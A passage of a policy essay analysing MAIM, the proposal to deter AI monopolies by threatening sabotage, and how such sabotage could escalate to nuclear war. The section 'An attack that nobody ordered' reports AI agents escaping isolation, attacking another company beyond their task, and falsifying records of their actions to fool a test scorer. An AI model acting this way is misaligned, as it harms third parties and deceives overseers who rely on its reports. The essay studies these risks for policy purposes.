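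Hendrycks and Khoja say poor visibility would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the problem. They also point out that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Arnold worries about a much faster breakthrough, in days or even minutes. A breakthrough that fast would defeat almost any policy that relied on responding to it, so it is more a reason to act early than to prefer some other kind of response.

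*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the appeal to inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make the rival accept inspectors, but the state making the threat needs inspectors to know when to carry it out. That state could instead threaten targets it can already see, including ones unrelated to AI, but this would look a lot like blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

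States could get out of the circle by starting with ordinary espionage and adding inspections later, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Espionage is feasible for now because most AI companies have lax security. But the companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, and each improvement in their security would make it harder for a foreign government to judge their progress.

### Where the red line would be

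A red line is a threshold that would provoke a response if a rival crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They distinguish this from the present, when AI assists human researchers.

A simple calculation suggests why the distinction matters. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating 90% of the work makes research ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from removing the last few human tasks, so it is reasonable to fear a recursion. But a foreign observer would find it very hard to tell 90% automation from 99%.

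Abecassis objects that this red line is about as late as a red line could be. A state that waited for a recursion to start would have almost no margin for error. He also expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, which would let a country approach the line through what strategists call salami slicing, taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A company may only want a model that is better at programming, but such a model will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training. Abecassis would therefore like states to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor chips and data centres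 more easily, but drawing the line there would also delay useful AI. It would also mean getting companies to give up data centres they have already built, which is usually harder than deterring them from doing something new.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also influence what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack at the arrival of "AGI" would be too vague, but they think regular talks could clarify the line over time. If talks failed, mild sabotage could show the rival that it had gone too far. Delaney gives the example of Russian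 aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

These examples show that deterrence can work even when rivals are unsure how a state will respond. But in each example, both sides would know what had happened, because a power cut or an aircraft crossing a border is hard to miss. With AI research, they might disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line.

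### Whether the threat is believable

The threat works only if the rival believes that the other state is able and willing to carry it out. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's early response to MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the rival would believe this. Their main reason, which Mazarr repeats in a later essay, was that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

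Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more exposed than this implies. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. The supply chains are fragile too. A company could protect itself better, but only by spending time and money it needs to stay competitive. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a capable state could do serious damage today. The damage might not last, though, since the project could continue with copies of the model and spare computing power.

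Abecassis reports some evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both projects, but he had yet to see a game in which any attack, even with missiles, halted AI development. As he admits, the sample is small, and the results depend on what the players and organisers assume about sabotage.

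China's willingness to attack is at least as doubtful as its ability. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague red lines work. If the threat does work, it should also help deter China from sabotaging American data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states would escalate in stages, so that each step made the next more believable. China may have trouble doing this. In his article for IAPS, Delaney lists options from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, and expects China to be much less likely to use the more severe ones. He also says China apparently has no long-range missiles that Americans could be sure were not nuclear. If deniable sabotage failed, China's next step might therefore be a launch that Washington could mistake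 for the start of a nuclear war. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Whether the leader would stop

Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might back down. The American public has shown little interest in dominating the world through AI, and would strongly prefer to avoid a nuclear war. Washington could achieve most of its aims in a world where China remained a great power. If China was worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI. China might not need to attack successfully, because it could claim to have hidden malicious code in American models and leave the Pentagon unsure whether to trust them.

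On the other hand, American politicians might see negotiating under threat as weakness. They might also think China was bluffing, since it did not act on many of its past "final warnings". If the project could continue in protected or widely dispersed data centres, they might decide to tolerate the attacks.

Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state threatened with sabotage may as well go ahead with its project, because giving in means losing the project, while ignoring the threat means losing it only if the sabotage works.

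The payoffs that *Against racing to AGI* uses to describe an AI race show how much this matters. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that the country holding back threatens sabotage, which would succeed with probability s and leave the racer with x. Racing is then worth

4(1 − s) + sx,

and the threat deters only if this is less than 3.

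| What a sabotaged racer is left with (x) | Chance of success (s) needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 3, the same as if it had never raced | No chance is high enough |
| 2 | Above 50% |
| 0 | Above 25% |

Sabotage therefore has to leave the racer worse off than if it had never raced. Wasted money would account for some of that loss, but a large project could be worth the risk. Abecassis explains the difficulty by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which makes an act unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return. MAIM starts as denial. If sabotage can only delay a project, states will be tempted to add punishment by threatening targets outside AI, which is much more likely to lead to a wider war.

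Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily to protect its project. It might choose safer research methods if it knew that a recursion was especially likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused all talks, others would know that its intentions were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist despite all this.

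This claim is more modest than the claim that MAIM would prevent a monopoly attempt, but the part about intentions is doubtful. A country that had just suffered sabotage would want to protect its data centres whether or not it sought a monopoly. If its rivals treated that protection as proof of hostility, the response to mild sabotage would become their evidence for more severe attacks.

### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

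The name MAIM invites a comparison with MAD, but they work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When the response comes | After an attack | Before a project succeeds |
| What provokes it | A nuclear strike | A degree of progress in AI |
| What the other side can see | Missiles being launched | Data centres, but little of the research inside |
| How certain the damage is | Very, if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, and possibly temporary |
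| What happens if a state waits | It can still retaliate later | It may lose the ability to stop the project |

A state that is unsure whether it is under attack can safely wait under MAD, provided that its submarines and hidden missiles will survive, but waiting is risky under MAIM. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then protect its project, so the threat of sabotage would stop working just when others needed it most. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

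*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of the contrast in a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of the attack. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is small enough to ignore, the prize must be worth more than 100 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of working. It must be worth more than 900 if the chance is 10%, and more than 9,900 if the chance is 1%. A state with secure nuclear forces can therefore make a first strike unattractive for almost any prize, and so can survive by waiting.

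In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting offers no such safety, because the model assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely and leaves it unable to retaliate. The loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. MAIM is meant to make up for the missing retaliation by moving the threat earlier, while the rival can still carry it out. But complete dominance is a strong assumption. If nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, it has less need of MAIM.

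Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too much on the comparison with MAD. MAD has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions, and MAIM is meant to last only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether a state can strike back after an attack. Nobody needs to know who carried out the sabotage either, because the risk of losing a project can discourage a state whoever is responsible.

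The last point is hard to reconcile with their answer on red lines, because a government would have to choose between sending a clear message and avoiding blame. A rival can't learn from sabotage that it has crossed China's red line unless it knows that China was responsible. An anonymous attack may still make a project look less worthwhile, but the victim won't know whose demands to meet, or how.

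Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call those efforts pre-emption, though the efforts were preventive. The comparison was more encouraging in September 2025, before the larger war of 2026. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Who would be the aggressor

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance, and a rival that threatens its project is only trying to preserve a balance of power. They argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could even count as an act of war.

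Few people see it that way today. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model is a normal and legitimate activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may well change, but under existing law, bombing a laboratory next year would still be a preventive attack, not self-defence.

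Both sides can be partly right, because a project to dominate other countries threatens them before anyone uses force, but an order to stop it or face attack is still coercion. The harder problem is that the accusing state would also judge whether the project was a monopoly attempt. Its own behaviour would probably be the best guide to its motives. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, it would look like a competitor trying to win, and Delaney expects the United States would then escalate. If China offered to accept the same limits, its claim of self-defence would be much easier to believe.

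An agreed rule, such as the proposed treaty against superintelligence, would help because governments could decide what was forbidden before accusing anyone of breaking it. But it would not bind countries that stayed out. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international ban on frontier AI development and said participating countries should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by air strike, even in a country that had not joined.

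Some Americans may not want to preserve the balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM could mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. Chinese leaders could easily take that hope as evidence that the United States was planning to overthrow them.

### Whether to keep AI projects vulnerable

Whether states would sabotage each other's projects is a separate question from whether anyone should help them do it. In his article for IAPS, Delaney compares the outcomes if MAIM leads to nuclear war, if MAIM leads to a joint slowdown, and if China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. A slowdown would give researchers more time to learn how to control superintelligence, but Americans would have to share the future with China.

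Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on values as well as risks. Suppose that a joint slowdown raises the chance of keeping control of AI from 50% to 80%. Count both nuclear war and loss of control as worth nothing, and a future that the United States dominates as worth 1. If a shared future is worth x, and MAIM brings a chance e of nuclear war but otherwise leads to the slowdown, MAIM is the better choice when

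0.8x(1 − e) > 0.5.

Someone who thinks a shared future would be just as good (x = 1) should accept up to a 37.5% risk of nuclear war. At x = 0.75, the limit falls to about 17%, and at x = 0.6, they should reject MAIM even if it carries no risk of war. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree on every probability but disagree about the policy because they value a shared future differently.

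Supporters of MAIM would have to deliberately keep AI projects open to attack. Delaney suggests that they build data centres away from military bases and cities, and stop short of the highest of five security levels, which would keep out even the best foreign spies. The security limit would change little at first, since *Against racing to AGI* reports that companies are thought to have reached only level two or three. But a government would find it hard to explain to voters why a rival should be able to break into its most valuable laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, so a country would need security that could stop criminals but not Chinese intelligence.

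People who would rather see the United States race ahead could instead protect and disperse its data centres and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Mazarr also wants AI projects to be harder to attack, as do Frelinger and Mueller in their Rideout strategy, but all three hope that rivals who can't gain from striking first will feel less pressure to try.

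## How a limited attack could grow into a general war

If deterrence failed, the first attack would probably be limited. The attacker would want to delay the rival's project without starting a war, and the victim would not want a war either. For the fighting to grow into a general war, in which both sides use most of their armed forces, the victim would first have to notice the attack, blame someone for it and retaliate. The attacker would then have to respond, and eventually one side would fear losing its nuclear weapons.

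India and Pakistan went through most of this sequence in 2025. On 22 April, gunmen murdered tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and two weeks later India fired missiles at what it called terrorist camps. Pakistan retaliated. By the fourth day the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, including one close to the headquarters of the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. They agreed to a ceasefire that day. The conflict shows that nuclear-armed states can stop fighting before it becomes a general war, but also that they can escalate a long way in four days.

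### Noticing the attack and naming the attacker

Unlike an air strike on a data centre, sabotage of a training run may look like a fault. If the victim never discovers the sabotage, it has nothing to retaliate for. Mistaking a fault for sabotage is more dangerous. Engineers looking for sabotage during a crisis may see it in an ordinary breakdown, and a government that already expects an attack may believe them. A project that can restore its work from saved copies has less reason to rush to a conclusion.

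The victim then has to work out who was responsible, a process called attribution. Investigators compare the attacker's tools, servers and habits with those in earlier attacks. This evidence is strong only if other attackers can't easily imitate it. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that China was behind an attack, and then find traces that a Chinese attack would leave 80% of the time. If attacks by others would leave the same traces only 5% of the time, the officials should now be 94% sure it was China, but if the figure for others is 40%, they should be only 67% sure. AI agents could make such weak evidence more common, because anyone can run the same downloadable model and leave similar traces.

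Doubt about who carried out an attack gives the victim a reason to wait, which helps to prevent escalation. It also makes the first attack more tempting, because the threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that many possible attacks on an AGI project, including cyberattacks and assassinations, could remain covert.

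### An attack that nobody ordered

Investigators may also look for a guilty government when there isn't one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the break-in at the company from start to finish. Hugging Face had used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours, but it still didn't know which model had carried them out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* recounts that OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source of the attack on 21 July.

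According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. OpenAI had told them to solve hacking problems in a test, some of which were accidentally impossible. It had not told them to attack the company, and the agents recognised that doing so was outside their task.

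A similar attack could be hard for a government to attribute. The agents in this case worked from another organisation's hijacked computer, so the evidence pointed first to a bystander. They had also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents did this to fool the software that scored the test, but false records would also make it harder for an innocent developer to clear its name.

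Even the motive was hard to establish. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's answers. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's account has limits, because its investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. But a foreign government would normally have much less evidence than METR did.

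Nobody took this break-in for an act of war. A government could mistake a similar break-in across a border for a state's attack, though this is an inference and not something METR found. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes the same guess in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), writing that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "This would be an international crisis." Beijing could truthfully say that the agents had acted without orders, but a guilty government would say the same. To prove it, China might have to show American investigators the developer's records, along with some of the secrets that both countries most want to protect.

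Leaders have faced this problem with people, too. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy's advisers thought the attack was a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. They had agreed days earlier to bomb the site responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy decided to wait. The crisis eased the next day.

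### Pressure at home

A government can more easily wait to respond if the public doesn't know about the attack. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American ones in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew but said nothing in public. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments often keep quiet about a rival's covert operations because public anger might force them to widen the war.

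That would be harder after an attack on a company. Hugging Face disclosed its attack within days of stopping the intruder and reported it to the police. Customers also notice when a service goes down. Since 2023, US rules have generally required listed companies to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, although the attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. A president might learn of an attack only a few days before voters do, and long before anyone is sure who was responsible.

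Voters may be less eager to retaliate than politicians expect. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did similar damage. This would give a president some room to respond mildly if a data centre were hacked, but much less if missiles had killed the people who worked there.

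### Why retaliation in kind may not deter

A government that decides to respond to an attack will probably want to do so proportionately. The obvious choice is tit-for-tat, in which a state answers each attack with a similar one. This can keep the peace between states that have similar things to lose. It works badly if the attacker is behind in AI, because the attacker may be glad to give up its own AI sector if the leader loses its sector too.

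Suppose that the trailing state's AI sector is worth A to it, that a rival's monopoly would do it harm worth M, and that the chance of such a monopoly is q. If both countries' AI sectors were destroyed, the trailing state would lose A but escape an expected loss of qM. Leaving aside the danger of a wider war, it should accept the trade if

qM > A.

If the monopoly would be ten times as bad for a state as losing its own AI sector, giving up that sector to prevent the monopoly looks attractive whenever the chance of a monopoly is above 10%. A state that thought the chance was much lower would have more to lose from this trade, but it would also have little reason to attack in the first place. Retaliation in kind is therefore least likely to deter the states with the strongest motive to attack.

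A small exchange of attacks would weaken the trailing state more than the leader. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If each destroyed an amount equal to half of China's total, the United States would lose only about 7% of its own. A trailing state gains from such an exchange only if the attacks are large enough to remove most of the leader's advantage. This gives it a reason to start with a large attack rather than escalate gradually, as supporters of MAIM recommend.

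To deter such an attacker, the leader would have to threaten something the attacker values more than its AI, such as its ports, power grid or armed forces. The two sides would probably disagree about what response was proportionate. The leader might feel it had lost the most important project in its history and consider a blockade restrained. The attacker, having damaged some computers, would see the blockade as the start of a war.

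The leader could also choose not to match the damage. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes because he thought killing 150 people would be disproportionate, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. A leader whose project could recover in a few weeks might show similar restraint and concentrate on repairs. Restraint would be much harder to accept if the project had lost a year, and with it the lead.

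### The second round

An attack that only delays the rival leaves the attacker with the same reason to attack and less time to do it. Once the rival knows that someone has been inside its networks, it will search them, and the attacker may soon lose any remaining hidden access. This puts the attacker under pressure to use that access while it still works.

The victim's precautions can make this worse. If the victim moves its researchers to a military base and stops publishing results, its project will look much like the secret national project the attacker feared.

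On the other hand, the first exchange of attacks may teach both sides more about each other's strength and resolve than threats could. The leader learns that its rival was not bluffing, and the attacker learns how much damage it can do. If they had misjudged each other, they should now be closer to a deal. But if the attacker mainly fears that the leader will break any promise once it is strong enough, fighting does not remove that fear.

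Governments could plan their responses in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises an American project to expect that a nuclear-armed rival might threaten attacks "up to and including nuclear strikes" if it thought the project was close to a decisive advantage. The paper recommends response plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, America's Cold War plan for nuclear war. That plan is an awkward model because its first version, from the early 1960s, gave the president little choice except an enormous attack that would have hit China as well as the Soviet Union, even if China had stayed out of the war. A plan for an AI crisis would be useful mainly if it gave leaders several ways to respond and several points at which they could stop.

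### Fear for the nuclear forces

Up to this point, both governments could still believe they were fighting over AI. That would change if one came to think the other was preparing to destroy its nuclear weapons. Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection, warns that such a state may feel an "imperative to strike first". Whether AI could make a disarming strike work would matter little, as long as the government believed the other side thought it could.

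Either side could cause this fear without meaning to attack nuclear weapons. James Acton argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that states use many of the same satellites, radars and communication networks for conventional and nuclear operations. An attack meant to win a conventional battle can therefore weaken the victim's nuclear command and look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

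AI could add to this entanglement. If a country's armed forces used a commercial data centre to analyse satellite images, an attacker who disabled the centre to stop a training run might also make it harder for those forces to watch for missiles. Even if the attacker did not know about the military use, the victim might find it hard to believe that this effect was unintended.

A government with submarines safely at sea can wait to see what the attacker does next. It can also tell the attacker privately which facilities are connected to its nuclear forces, although this would give the attacker a list of targets. The attacker can leave satellites and military networks alone. The drawbacks of these precautions are small compared with a nuclear war, but several require a government to trust a state that has just attacked it.

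### What the models and exercises suggest

In the simplest of Philip Root's June 2026 games for RAND, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, used the same kind of game to model the decision whether to accelerate. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the contest less stable.

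The result for repeated play is surprising, since rivals who expect to meet again usually have more reason to hold back. A race could weaken that reason by making another round less likely, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Suppose each side gets 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage, while a state that sabotages a restrained rival gets 5. If one act of sabotage ends all future restraint, holding back is worthwhile only when the chance of another round is at least 50%. If a breakthrough that ends the contest has a 60% chance of arriving each round, the chance of another round is at most 40%, so both sides should sabotage now.

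In Root's final version, the two countries also share dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, and these could make cooperation possible. The games help show which conditions push rivals towards sabotage, but they can't be used to estimate how likely sabotage is, because the result depends on payoffs that the modeller chooses.

Exercises with people, by contrast, test what experienced officials and analysts say they would do. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, described by Predd and colleagues, participants played senior American officials advising the president. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in the spring of 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

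The players first heard that a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and robots, killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted water and power systems. Nobody knew who had done it. If China was responsible, the players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move quickly to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a runaway AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to shut down networks before the AI spread.

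In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that a runaway AI was behind the attacks. A government that had spent the week mobilising against China would then have needed China's help. The players saw this problem and looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. But uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive options.

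This is the most direct evidence that misattribution could turn an accident into a war, but it shows only what Americans say in a meeting. No Chinese team took part to deny the accusation or respond to a mobilisation. The researchers wrote the crisis, adjusted it between runs, and used the exercise to find out what information and plans officials would need. Four runs can't show how often a real government would make the same choice.

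CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game that did include an opponent, an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. On 21 July 2026, a bipartisan group from two committees of the House of Representatives played the US government against it. The game began with a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI software that schedules cargo.

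The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it attacked the commercial software that connected them, and then the data used to make decisions. CSIS argues that a short disruption could be valuable because American leaders would spend the time working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one. The game can't show what American leaders would decide, because its American players placed defences but had no chance to retaliate. An AI trained on past Chinese operations also may not behave as Chinese leaders would in an unprecedented crisis.

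A larger set of games dealt with the last step, fear for the nuclear forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams knew that their own nuclear command network was vulnerable to cyberattack, and some had a secret way to attack the enemy's. Fear about their own vulnerability did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, though it led some to delegate or automate the decision to launch. Players who trusted their cyberweapon were more dangerous, because they became bolder about attacking the enemy's nuclear forces. If real leaders behave the same way, the side with the better AI might be the one that escalates a crisis.

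Language models seem less able than people to stop escalating. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* discusses a King's College London simulation in which models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The result is weak evidence of how presidents would act, but it matters if leaders begin to rely on such models for advice, even though American law and a 2024 understanding between the United States and China keep the final decision with people.

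### Why the fighting might stop early

In July 2025, Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak argued in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly. As RAND summarises the article, AI could tempt a state to exploit a new advantage or to attack before a rival gained one. It could make aggression less burdensome, or cause upheaval at home that leaders try to deflect abroad. It could also take military action by accident, or give leaders bad advice. The article argues that the usual restraints would still apply in all six cases, because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis procedures catch some of the mistakes.

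History gives this view a good deal of support. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three pre-emptive wars among all wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. States have often feared an attack without rushing to strike first. Cyberattacks have a mild record too. Sulmeyer, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), writes that publicly known operations have mostly had tactical uses and fallen short of what strategists expected. He thinks AI could change some of the reasons for this, though not all of them equally.

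The argument is most convincing about the first attack. By the time a state attacks a nuclear-armed rival's most valued project, some of the usual restraints have failed, and the leaders involved are not typical of those who managed earlier crises. Human oversight also looks less dependable than it did in 2025, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company over several days.

A general war could also start deliberately, with each government choosing to escalate because it expects the other to back down after the next step. The danger of nuclear war should make both look for a way out, as India and Pakistan did, but it would restrain leaders less if they thought stopping would leave them at the mercy of a rival's AI.

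## What American, Chinese and Russian leaders appear to believe

Leaders would risk a war over a rival's AI only if they believed that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage and that force could prevent it. There is little public evidence of what American, Chinese and Russian leaders believe about either point. All three governments treat AI as a source of national power, but they could do so without holding either belief.

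Public statements are the weakest evidence, because they are easy to make. On 19 November 2026 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT (2026), a Russian state broadcaster, although none of the leading developers is Russian. Budgets and deployments are better evidence, because governments have to give up something else to pay for them, but they rarely show what a government fears. Private views would be the best evidence, but the public usually hears them from other people, who have their own reasons for passing them on.

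An example with invented numbers shows why a government's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than what its press prints. Suppose an analyst thinks Chinese leaders are equally likely to be calm or alarmed about American AI. Confident articles in the state press should hardly change the analyst's mind, because an alarmed government would probably print them too. If such articles would appear 90% of the time under calm leaders and 70% under alarmed ones, the chance that the leaders are calm rises only from 50% to 56%. Now suppose instead that China passes up AI chips it could have bought. If calm leaders would do this 60% of the time and alarmed ones 20%, the chance that they are calm rises from 50% to 75%.

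### American talk of dominance

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. In a statement at the front, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan is about removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American AI to allies. According to the plan, having the largest "AI ecosystem" would let America set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Trump's words sound like a call for monopoly, but the government wants foreigners to buy American AI, so it isn't trying to keep all of it to itself, though it could still hold back the best models.

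Some American hawks were disappointed by the plan. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) complain that it mentions China only twice and lacks a geopolitical perspective. They also object to the 2026 National Defense Strategy, in which the Pentagon says that "a decent peace" China could accept is possible. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny China AI as broadly as it can, so they would have welcomed a plan to dominate China. That they didn't find one is some evidence that the policy is less ambitious than the slogan.

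Senior American officials have disagreed about how much is at stake. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* that if America paused its AI development and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Three months later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong and that the leading models were converging in performance. Vance's fear could support a preventive attack, while Sacks's view gives little reason for one. Both men made these statements before AI progress sped up in 2026.

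Former officials can speak more frankly than serving ones. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in a March 2025 interview that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's term and that America needed to build them first for military and economic reasons. This suggests that at least some people in Biden's White House privately took AGI seriously, but Buchanan's successors may not share his view.

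Trump's own position is unclear. He announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security problem, though the threat he has in mind could be hackers or runaway AI as easily as China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). He evidently cares about staying ahead, but that doesn't show he would be willing to fight over it.

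Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He wanted American laboratories to respond by keeping their lead, and he did not threaten Chinese ones. He also said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and related technology. An official who believes this has little reason to fear a Chinese monopoly soon, although the American lead in models is much shorter.

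The government's spending also suggests it is leaving most of the race to companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 800 times the combined maximum value of those contracts. Classified budgets could narrow this gap, though probably not by much.

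### When every AI is "super intelligence"

American documents have recently become harder to interpret. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in all its documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). The new term covers ordinary chatbots, so an American official who uses it may have no opinion about whether AI will ever be vastly better than people.

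The change has already caused suspicion in Moscow. Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, who linked the term to an American strategy of technological dominance. He was probably making a rhetorical point, but there is a serious risk of real misunderstanding. An intelligence agency searching American documents for signs of a superintelligence project would now find the term everywhere, and could more easily miss a real project.

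### Chinese opposition to monopoly

Chinese officials say publicly that no country should monopolise AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, through which countries would share technology and agree on rules.

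A government that feared an American monopoly would make proposals like China's, but so would one that wanted customers and influence in developing countries. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that Beijing knows it is behind in AI models and hardware, and wants rules that Americans would obey and China would ignore. They give no direct evidence of this intention. But they are right that a state that is behind gains from slowing the leader, so China's proposals don't prove that it would accept limits on itself.

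China's domestic AI policy emphasises adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, across industry, science, health care and government services. Putting AI in factories and clinics would be an odd priority if China's leaders expected the first country to build superintelligence to win everything within a few years.

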